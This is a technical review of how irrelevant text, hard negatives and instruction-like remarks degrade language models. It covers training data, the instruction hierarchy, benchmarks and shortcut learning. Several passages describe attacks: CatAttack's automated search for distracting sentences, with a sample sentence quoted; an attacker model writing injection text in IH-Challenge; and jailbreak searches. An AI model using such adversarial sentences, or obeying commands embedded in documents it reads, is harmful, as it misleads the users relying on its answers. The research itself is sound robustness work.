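The reinforcement-learning stage for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 used 171,950 prompts. About 64,000 are maths problems, 38,000 test whether the model follows precise instructions, 20,000 are coding tasks, and the remaining 50,000 or so are general chat. The maths checker compares the final answer with a reference, and the code checker runs the program on test cases. For chat, a language model scores each response from 0 to 1. If the scoring model is given the same noisy prompt as the model in training, the same distractor could mislead it too.

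Maths and coding problems usually contain what the solver needs and little else. They may include an unnecessary number as a trap, but rarely a paragraph about something unrelated. Some experiments also limit the length of the prompt. *PreFT* (2026), which tests a more efficient form of fine-tuning, allows at most 512 tokens for problems from GSM8K and 2,048 for those from MATH, a harder collection, so a long document wouldn't fit in either.

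Each instruction-following task adds at most five checkable requirements to a prompt, such as a length limit or a word that the response must contain. The model gets a reward of 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, so it never gets a reward for recognising that a command in the text was meant for someone else. This plausibly makes models more likely to obey residue that looks like an instruction, though these data alone can't show it.

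Developers also remove some noise on purpose. For Olmo 3's chat tasks, its developers had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts from the Tulu 3 SFT data to make them clearer. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt from another model and discarded prompts whose responses matched the reference answer very poorly or very well, partly to remove noisy examples. The WildChat conversations they used for this stage are messier and include changes of topic.

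GRPO needs a contrast between responses too. In the version used for Olmo 3, the advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of attempts on the same prompt. Suppose the model tries the lamp problem eight times and the sister's delivery charge misleads it twice. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and each misled one has −0.75, and training discourages the use of the distractor. If the distractor misleads all eight attempts, or none of them, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

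Difficulty filters can remove these prompts. For the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers sampled eight responses per prompt before training and dropped prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. This filter would discard the lamp problem, solved in six of eight attempts, as too easy. Filtering this way is a sensible way to save computation, but it removes easy problems on which a distractor causes only occasional errors. The developers did not apply this filter to the instruction-following version.

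### Ranking instructions by source

Some developers train models to give different weight to text from different sources. OpenAI researchers introduced this idea, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. In its current form, the system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's message, and the output of tools such as search engines. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

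Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the rule. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of responses still allowed after considering the higher-ranked sources, and let $C_i$ be the set that satisfies the instructions from the next source. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response belongs to both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

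The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and ignores it if it can't.

This rule works well against planted commands but less well against instruction-like residue. Suppose a user asks for the names in a report that a tool retrieves, and the report contains a manager's comment asking for a numbered list. A numbered list of names satisfies both requests, so a model following the rule literally would obey the comment. Developers may want tool output to carry no authority, since the original scheme treated it as untrusted, but the rule applies only when instructions conflict. If the user instead pastes the report into the chat, the comment is part of the user's message and has the same rank as the request.

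*IH-Challenge* is also a reinforcement-learning dataset for training this behaviour. Each task has a higher-ranked source's rule, such as a requirement to answer in valid JSON, and a gap for a lower-ranked source's message. During training, an attacking model fills the gap with text meant to make the model being trained break the rule, testing drafts on that model's current version and revising them. A short program then checks the response. One group of tasks contains harmless requests written to look forbidden, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

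Training GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, in this way raised its average score on 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, with small losses in chat quality. The method resembles a search for adversarial distractors, but it finds commands. For many tasks, the program checks only the rule, so a response in valid JSON can earn the full reward even if an irrelevant fact has made its content wrong.

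Other studies use preference pairs or reinforcement learning for the same purpose. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) places conflicting text-processing instructions in the system message and the user's message. Programs write the correct response to each instruction, so the rejected response is exactly what the model would produce if it obeyed the wrong instruction. These pairs meet the condition for teaching resistance to commands, but not to facts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to system prompts paired with user prompts. The two prompts conflict in half of the pairings, and none of the pairings include tool output.

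Training for the instruction hierarchy can include harmless text without teaching the model to ignore it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, one of them for documents and tool output. Of the DPO examples with no conflict at that rank, 70% include a harmless document or tool output in the prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every document as an attack. Some of this text may well be irrelevant to the request. But the preferred and rejected responses differ in how they handle some other conflict, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to ignore a distracting document.

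Training that teaches models to rank commands leaves out random documents, hard negatives and adversarial distractors, because these contain no commands. A model can correctly treat a search result as data rather than instructions and still take the wrong number from it.

### Noise in tool-using environments

Reinforcement learning with tools exposes a model to irrelevant text without anyone having to write it. *Nemotron 3 Super* used 21 training environments, including long-context tasks, conversations that involve tools, and command-line work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also lists search and software engineering. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA added an environment where the model searches and reads American company filings, then submits an answer with its sources. A search for one company's revenue can easily return the figure for the wrong year, a typical hard negative.

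These tasks can produce the contrast that preference pairs often lack. NVIDIA sampled 16 attempts per task for Ultra. If some rely on the wrong year's filing and fail while others find the right one and succeed, training favours the successful attempts. But attempts may run different searches and see different pages, so one can succeed because its query was better, without having to ignore a misleading page. This training therefore teaches the model to avoid retrieving misleading pages as well as to ignore them.

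If search results are useless during training, a model may learn only to avoid searching. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained models with several search engines, one of which returned random passages from Wikipedia. With that engine, the model quickly learned to stop searching, which was reasonable but gave it little practice with noisy results. Weaker search engines also led to worse final performance than stronger ones, so simply making the results noisier is unlikely to produce a robust model.

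*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes another shortcut. When the document collection lacked the evidence for a training question, the model could still earn the reward by guessing the answer from memory. An outcome reward is the same whether the model guesses correctly or finds the answer in a document. A model trained this way may seem resistant to irrelevant passages because it makes little use of any passage, which would be a problem whenever the documents are more up to date than its memory.

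Some noise in these environments is relevant to the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools return an error message at random during training and then tested the models with working tools. The models coped with low failure rates in training, but performed clearly worse when 10% of calls failed. An error message is relevant to the next step because the model needs to respond by trying again or using another tool. Practice with failed calls may make a model more persistent without making it better at ignoring a convincing but useless search result.

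Tool environments therefore offer some practice with unrelated pages, long logs and hard negatives from search engines, and with residue when a retrieved document happens to contain it. They offer less practice with distractors in the user's own request. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), developers usually train agents on carefully curated instructions in stable environments. Adversarial distractors are also missing unless somebody searches for them. NVIDIA searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by attacking an early version of Nemotron 3 Super, and it used the most effective ones in reinforcement learning. A similar procedure could find irrelevant facts that cause wrong answers, but none of the environments NVIDIA lists for that model does this.

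The noise that occurs naturally in training doesn't seem to be enough to make models robust. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to tasks for tool-using models and found that accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, with losses for nearly every model. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved agents under clean conditions, but much of the gain disappeared when user instructions were ambiguous and tool feedback was imperfect. These tests mix several kinds of noise, so the losses can't all be attributed to irrelevant text.

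## What deployed models are given to read, and what distractors cost them

How much irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy depends mainly on the kind of text. Thousands of tokens of meaningless text barely changed the average accuracy of a strong 2026 model but changed its answers to some questions. Text written to resemble the question lowered the overall scores of slightly older models by 30% or more.

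### What ends up in the input

A retrieval system places passages from a search engine next to the user's question. It usually supplies several, because any single passage may not contain the answer. If only one of five passages of equal length contains it, 80% of the retrieved text is unnecessary.

Agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, collect even more text. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads long source files, logs and tool outputs before making a small edit, and a computer-use agent that looks through a long series of screenshots before each step. Long chats accumulate old requests, and pasted documents can contain leftover text from a web page's buttons and menus, or side remarks from emails. Su and colleagues report that they repeatedly saw models act on such remarks in real deployments, but they don't say how often.

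These accounts describe the irrelevant text without measuring its share of the input, so the proportions in the benchmarks below are their designers' choices. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 tokens of nonsense come before a fairly short question, so almost the whole input is irrelevant. Most distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000 tokens. DistractionIF hides three remarks in a document of a few hundred Chinese characters, most of which the model needs for its task. The results show how much a certain kind of distractor harms performance when it is present, but not how often users encounter it.

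### Meaningless text

Zhang and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each of four test sets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields), and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They put the invented words in a separate message before each question. They turned off reasoning, the working that many recent models write before answering, or set it to the lowest level for models that always reason.

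The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four sets. The table shows all eight models' results on GPQA-Diamond, in percentage points. INS and WTD are corrected for chance differences.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
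| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The worst-affected tenth of this set is 19 questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost more than half of its accuracy points on its own worst 19, although its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the least stable model by INS, but its overall accuracy rose by 8.5 points. GPT-5.5 did well on both measures across the four sets, but its accuracy still fell by 12.2 points on its worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions.

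To check their correction for chance, Zhang and colleagues selected the worst tenth using half of the sampled answers and measured the loss on the other half. This gave a WTD of 15.6 (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.4) for GPT-5.5 on GPQA and 61.7 (40.0 to 74.8) for Mistral-Large-3. The losses are therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, but the intervals are too wide to rank models with similar scores.

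It's hard to predict which questions a distractor will affect. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes on the same questions was 0.00. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, because a single model's changes had an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its answers. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the nonsense text would help or hurt. A developer therefore can't expect a list of fragile questions from one model to work for another.

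Invented words are an artificial distractor, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random webpages, random tokens and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same test set. All three made its answers less stable, and the conversation produced the highest INS. They suggest this is because the earlier questions and answers closely resemble the task.

The distractor's length had less effect than one might expect. Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability on MMLU-Pro. WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, but levelled off after about 100 for GPT-5.5. Different lengths also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 was only 0.08, so passing a test with a short distractor is weak evidence of how the model will answer the same question after a long one.

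### Documents, chats and hard negatives

NoisyBench covers a wider range of tasks. Lee and colleagues built it from eleven existing test sets, grouped into answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The alignment group includes BBQ, which tests for social bias, and two sets of questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct. The tool-use group has two customer-service tasks, for an airline and a shop. Each of the 2,766 questions appears once without a distractor and once each with random documents, random chat history and a hard negative.

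The retrieval test sets already included hard negatives. For the reasoning and alignment questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long documents that share a question's topic and style but don't help answer it. The table shows each model's overall score.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
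| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model scored lower with every kind of distractor, and hard negatives lowered scores the most. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop varied widely by task. Its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining evidence from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop task. Developers would learn more from the results for the tasks closest to their own product than from the overall score.

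The largest drop was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, when it was given hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell by at most 38.3%, and the other six models lost between 30.3% and 43.9% with hard negatives. The abstract, however, reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", and the introduction includes Gemini-2.5-Pro in this claim. The version that Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 has a different subtitle but repeats the 80% claim.

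Even for the small model, the size of the drop depends on how one averages the scores. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which for scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{1/x_1 + \dots + 1/x_n}.$$

A score close to zero has a large reciprocal and can pull the whole harmonic mean down. With hard negatives, the model's score on the shop task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and $1/0.8$ alone makes up 72% of the sum in the denominator. Without this task, the harmonic mean falls from 41.5 to 20.3, or about 51%. An ordinary average over all eleven tasks falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. The model still lost about half of its performance, but the 80% figure mostly reflects one task it could already barely do.

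Gemini-2.5-Pro had no score that close to zero, so its result depends less on the averaging method. With hard negatives, its ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a drop of 29% instead of 38%.

The individual scores also raise a question. Lee and colleagues say that where a benchmark used accuracy, they used pass@k instead, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They set $k$ to 8 if the benchmark had no value of its own. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected score is

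$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Guessing at random among four options would then give a pass@8 of 90%. The small model scored only 30.0 on GPQA-Diamond without distractors, so either it kept making the same mistakes or the GPQA score isn't based on eight attempts. The value of $k$ matters because pass@8 hardly changes when a distractor lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 50%. The tool tasks instead give credit only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which makes a similar loss of reliability look much larger when $k$ is greater than one.

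The paper's section on alignment also does not match its results table. The text attributes drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1 to random distractors, but the table lists both lower scores under hard negatives, which are written to resemble the question. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats, so most of the damage on BBQ came from hard negatives. The broader claim about random distractors still has some support from the survival-instinct questions, where random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5.

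Distractors sometimes strengthened safety behaviour instead of weakening it. When Lee and colleagues tested harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, adding random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%. Refusals didn't generally rise in a separate test with harmless requests. The researchers suspect that irrelevant text can make a jailbreak stand out more, but they didn't test this.

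Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, and let them plan over several steps. The tools improved results on clean inputs, but with distractors the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers think the agent carries a conclusion drawn from a distractor into later steps and calls more tools because of it. This would be a serious problem for real agents, because often no one checks their intermediate steps.

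### Remarks that look like instructions

DistractionIF tests how well models ignore leftover text that looks like instructions. Su and colleagues gave each example one task, such as translating text or extracting names, and three misleading remarks chosen at random from a pool of common ones. Gemini 3 Pro worked the remarks into a realistic document as side comments, to-do notes or forwarded messages. It also wrote the correct output and five yes-or-no criteria for judging a response.

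The five criteria are whether the model did the task, ignored each of the three remarks, and used the right format. A response must meet all five to pass, so a model that resists each remark 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes would pass only about 51% of the examples if its errors were independent. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several representative models and found few disagreements.

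Each document appears in three formats. In the first, the task and the document are in the same message. In the second, the user sends the document and gives the task in a later message. In the third, the task is in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and the user's message contains only the document.

Without reasoning, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Larger models did worse in all three formats. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally scored higher, but the remarks affected all of them to some degree. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the examples and the correct outputs.

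Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for structure in a document and treat a comment about formatting as part of the job, while the smallest ones process everything as plain text. To test this, they compared the probabilities that models gave to correct responses and to 131 bad responses from the largest Qwen3 model. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, it is

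$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

For the smallest model, the bad responses had an average perplexity of 11.96 and the correct ones 5.33, a ratio of 2.24. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 3.69 and 2.85, a ratio of 1.30. The larger model still assigned higher probability to the correct responses, but by a smaller margin.

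This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. A large Qwen3 model wrote the bad responses and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, so the bad responses may have lower perplexity under larger Qwen3 models because their style is similar. Perplexity also tends to fall for all kinds of text as models get larger. A better test would compare two responses by the same writer that differ only in whether they follow a remark.

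### Why the benchmarks disagree

Part of the disagreement between the first two benchmarks disappears when we compare results for the same model on the same kind of question. On GPQA-Diamond, the invented words lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 2.1 points, and NoisyBench's random documents lowered its score by 2.9. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model used high reasoning effort in NoisyBench and low in the other benchmark, and the scoring may also have differed. Still, they give little reason to think the benchmarks contradict each other about the effect of unrelated text on science questions.

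Much of the remaining gap comes from differences between the tasks. In NoisyBench, random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's overall score by 15.1%, with the largest loss on the survival-instinct questions. Zhang and colleagues included no alignment or tool tasks, and their questions don't require the model to combine evidence across documents. Irrelevant text could do more harm in such tasks because the model has to search the surrounding text for what it needs and can't ignore everything except the question.

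The kind of distractor matters too. A document on the same topic can suggest a plausible wrong idea, whereas an invented word contains no false fact or command. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. They also found that mixing kinds of distractor did more harm than using any single kind at the same total length. Length alone therefore can't explain the results, especially as the distractors in the two benchmarks are roughly similar in length.

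Model size affects these problems differently. In a separate NoisyBench experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were generally more robust, with the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion and almost none between 14 and 32 billion. In DistractionIF, larger models from the same family were less robust, a difference that a single robustness score would hide. Better reading comprehension can help a model identify facts that are irrelevant to a question, but it may also help the model recognise a stray comment as a possible instruction.

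The models NoisyBench tested, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are also older than GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were used in the experiments with invented words. So neither the stability of GPT-5.5 nor the large drop for Gemini-2.5-Pro shows whether newer models can handle hard negatives. All three papers appeared between January and July 2026, so their results don't cover models released since September.

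Finally, the metrics can make similar behaviour look better or worse. Average accuracy can stay the same while INS and WTD rise. The harmonic mean in NoisyBench gives the most weight to a model's weakest task, and DistractionIF gives no credit for ignoring two remarks out of three. These choices are defensible, but it makes little sense to compare a 0.9-point change on one benchmark with an 80% drop on another.

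### Distractors found by search

Adversarial distractors cause large drops in accuracy partly because researchers keep only the ones that work. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes CatAttack, an automated search for short, irrelevant sentences that make reasoning models more likely to answer a maths problem incorrectly when added to it. The best-known, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

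According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o wrote the candidate sentences, the cheaper DeepSeek V3 tried the altered problems, and a third model judged whether the attack had worked. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the sentences raised the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%.

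These sentences don't depend on the question, unlike the additions in *Breaking Focus*, which a model wrote separately for each multiple-choice question. An attacker could find one on a cheap model and reuse it on many problems and on a more expensive model. Zhang and colleagues found that different models are sensitive on different questions, but they drew their invented words at random, whereas this search kept the sentences that did the most damage. A few sentences may work on many models even if most irrelevant text affects each model differently.

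As with *Breaking Focus*, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what an ordinary irrelevant remark would do.

The percentage increases are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Doubling a 2% error rate adds 2 percentage points, while doubling a 20% rate adds 20. A relative increase is useful for showing that an attack works, but judging its practical effect requires the error rates with and without the attack.

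### Whether longer reasoning helps

There is evidence that more reasoning can help a model identify irrelevant material, and also that it can give the model more opportunity to use that material.

Moderate reasoning helped in the experiments with invented words. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low on MMLU-Pro, INS and WTD fell sharply, and the model came close to GPT-5.5. Its accuracy without the invented words also rose, from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to work step by step lowered its INS on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4.

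The benefit had limits. Raising effort from medium to high didn't lower WTD for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. On short factual questions, step-by-step prompting reduced GPT-4.1's WTD only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't remember.

The types of error suggest why reasoning helps. A model that compared GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers classified about 62% of the errors that the invented words introduced on MMLU-Pro without reasoning as calculation mistakes. High reasoning effort largely removed these, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Writing out the steps helps prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it may not help a model that has misunderstood the question.

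Lee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with hard negatives. They sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer answers. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some tasks, such as the shop task, and less accurate on others, such as BBQ. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and task in this analysis.

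This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it may seem, because the researchers didn't make the model think longer and only observed that its longer answers were more often wrong. A confused model may reason for longer, in which case the confusion causes both the length and the error, and cutting the reasoning short wouldn't necessarily make the answer right. Distractors similar to the question led to both longer reasoning and lower accuracy, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that the extra reasoning causes the errors.

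Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, which controls how much a model draws on each part of the input. Qwen3-4B attended more to the distractor when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This supports the view that the distractor caused the errors, but again it doesn't show that shorter reasoning would have prevented them.

Sorting answers by length comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which looks for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. The University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn't always better* gives a simple example, which is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The researchers added irrelevant details to similar problems, such as a 46% probability that the cat and dog being counted have certain weights. The answer is still two, but the probability looks like something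 to use in the calculation.

Gema and colleagues found that Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors better but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. So the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model, even when the distractors are the same.

Whether longer reasoning hurts accuracy also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it was larger than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers then designed new tasks to find conditions where longer reasoning does harm. Their results show that such conditions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. They still call extra reasoning promising, but warn that it can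 reinforce flawed reasoning patterns.

DistractionIF gave mixed results when Su and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 models. Reasoning lowered the pass rates of the small and medium dense models (up to 32 billion parameters), which use all of their parameters for every token. It raised the pass rates of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two of these three are much larger than the dense models, and the researchers warn that they can't fully separate the effect of design from that of size. The smallest has 30 billion parameters in total, about the same as the largest dense model, so total size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But those two models may also differ in how Qwen trained them.

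One plausible interpretation is that reasoning protects against accidental slips, while its effect on tempting distractors depends on whether the model has learned to reject them. Invented words give the model nothing to reason about, so it spends most of its extra reasoning on the question. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote less reasoning when the invented words were present, about 1,630 tokens on average instead of 2,040, and its accuracy hardly changed. A hard negative gives the model something to examine, and a remark about formatting gives it something to consider obeying. In either case, the model could end up rejecting the text or using it.

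The studies can't settle this because they used different distractors, models and measures of reasoning. A better experiment would take one model and one set of questions, add either invented words or hard negatives, and raise the reasoning effort in steps for both. If more effort reduced instability with the invented words but lowered accuracy with the hard negatives, the kind of distractor would explain much of the conflict. If more effort helped in both cases, the long answers that scored poorly in NoisyBench would more likely be a result of confusion than its cause.

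## Why training on clean prompts can leave a model brittle

A model may solve a word problem every time and then get it wrong when the prompt also mentions an irrelevant detail, such as a neighbour's shampoo. One explanation is that post-training included too few prompts with such details. The model would then have learned a method that works on clean problems, while nothing in the training data exposed its weakness on noisy ones.

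Let $p$ be the share of prompts in actual use that contain distractors. The expected error of a model $f$ in use is then

$$R(f) = (1-p)\,R_{\text{clean}}(f) + p\,R_{\text{dist}}(f),$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is its error on clean prompts and $R_{\text{dist}}$ its error on prompts with distractors. Training on clean prompts alone lowers the first term and puts no direct pressure on the second. Suppose 30% of prompts in use contain distractors, and two models each get 5% of clean prompts wrong. If one gets 6% of the noisy prompts wrong and the other 40%, their overall error rates are 5.3% and 15.5%. A test set of clean prompts would show no difference between them.

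Real training data include some prompts with distractors, so the average error in training roughly follows the same formula, with a smaller share $q$ in place of $p$. If $q$ is 1%, the second model's average error on the training prompts is 0.34 percentage points higher than the first's, and a slight improvement on clean prompts would outweigh that. Both shares depend on the kind of distractor, and nobody has published a measurement of either.

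A method that works on clean prompts might also work on noisy ones, so the formula alone doesn't show that clean training produces a brittle model. It would also have to be true that some methods do equally well on clean prompts but differ on noisy ones, and that training tends to produce a method that fails on the noisy ones.

### Two rules for word problems

To illustrate the first claim, suppose a baker sells 12 rolls in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and the question is how many rolls she sells that day. One rule for solving this is to work out the operation from the wording and apply it to every number given. Another is to apply it only to the numbers the question needs. Both give 27. If we add the irrelevant fact that the bakery has 4 ovens, the first rule gives 31 and the second still gives 27.

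More clean problems can't separate the two rules, however many a developer adds. Imagine a model that follows the "every number" rule with probability $w$ and the other rule the rest of the time. If the rules give the correct answer with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the training loss on a problem is

$$-\log\big(wa + (1-w)b\big),$$

and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $(b-a)/(wa+(1-w)b)$. On a clean problem $a = b = 1$, so the derivative is zero and training leaves $w$ where it was. On the problem with the ovens $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the derivative is $1/(1-w)$ and training pushes $w$ down. A single noisy example therefore carries information that a million clean ones lack.

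The example shows that clean data can fit both rules, but it doesn't predict how a particular model will handle an extra number. A real language model doesn't simply learn one rule or the other. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the model still solved most of the altered problems, so it was often ignoring the extra number. The example also assumes that clean problems never include an unused number, but some maths problems include one as a trap.

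### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Machine-learning researchers knew about this problem long before chatbots. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations instead of their shapes.

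At least three rules fit those training pictures of stars and moons: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule a model learned. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule people had in mind, here shape, the intended solution, but nothing in the pictures marked it as such. Like location in the pictures, "combine every number" fits clean word problems without being the intended solution.

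Geirhos and colleagues write that the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, could not have used location in their example. The usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. This gives some support to the second claim, because combining every number doesn't require judging relevance and may well be simpler to learn. But the star-and-moon network had no earlier training. Before post-training, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it full of digressions, and may already have a good way to judge relevance.

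A related idea is underspecification. According to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate

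$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

so early case counts determine this difference but not the two parameters separately. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ the rate is 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ it is also 0.2. Yet in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30%. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues obtained predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ from which the fitting started.

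They found the same thing with real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different representatives from groups of variants that usually occur together. All the models performed about equally well on British participants in a large medical database, but their performance on the other participants varied much more. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.135, so a developer who picked the model that did best on British participants would have learned little about how well it would do on the others.

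D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, in which the best model for the training data has to rely on a misleading feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have made the classifier less accurate on the training data. The bakery example has no such conflict, because the rule that ignores the ovens also solves every clean problem correctly.

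However, a conflict appears if the model judges relevance imperfectly. Suppose the careful rule wrongly discards a needed number in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clean problems, and fails on a fraction $\delta$ of noisy ones. The "every number" rule makes no errors on clean problems and fails on all noisy ones. When a share $q$ of the training problems are noisy, the careful rule has the lower average error only if

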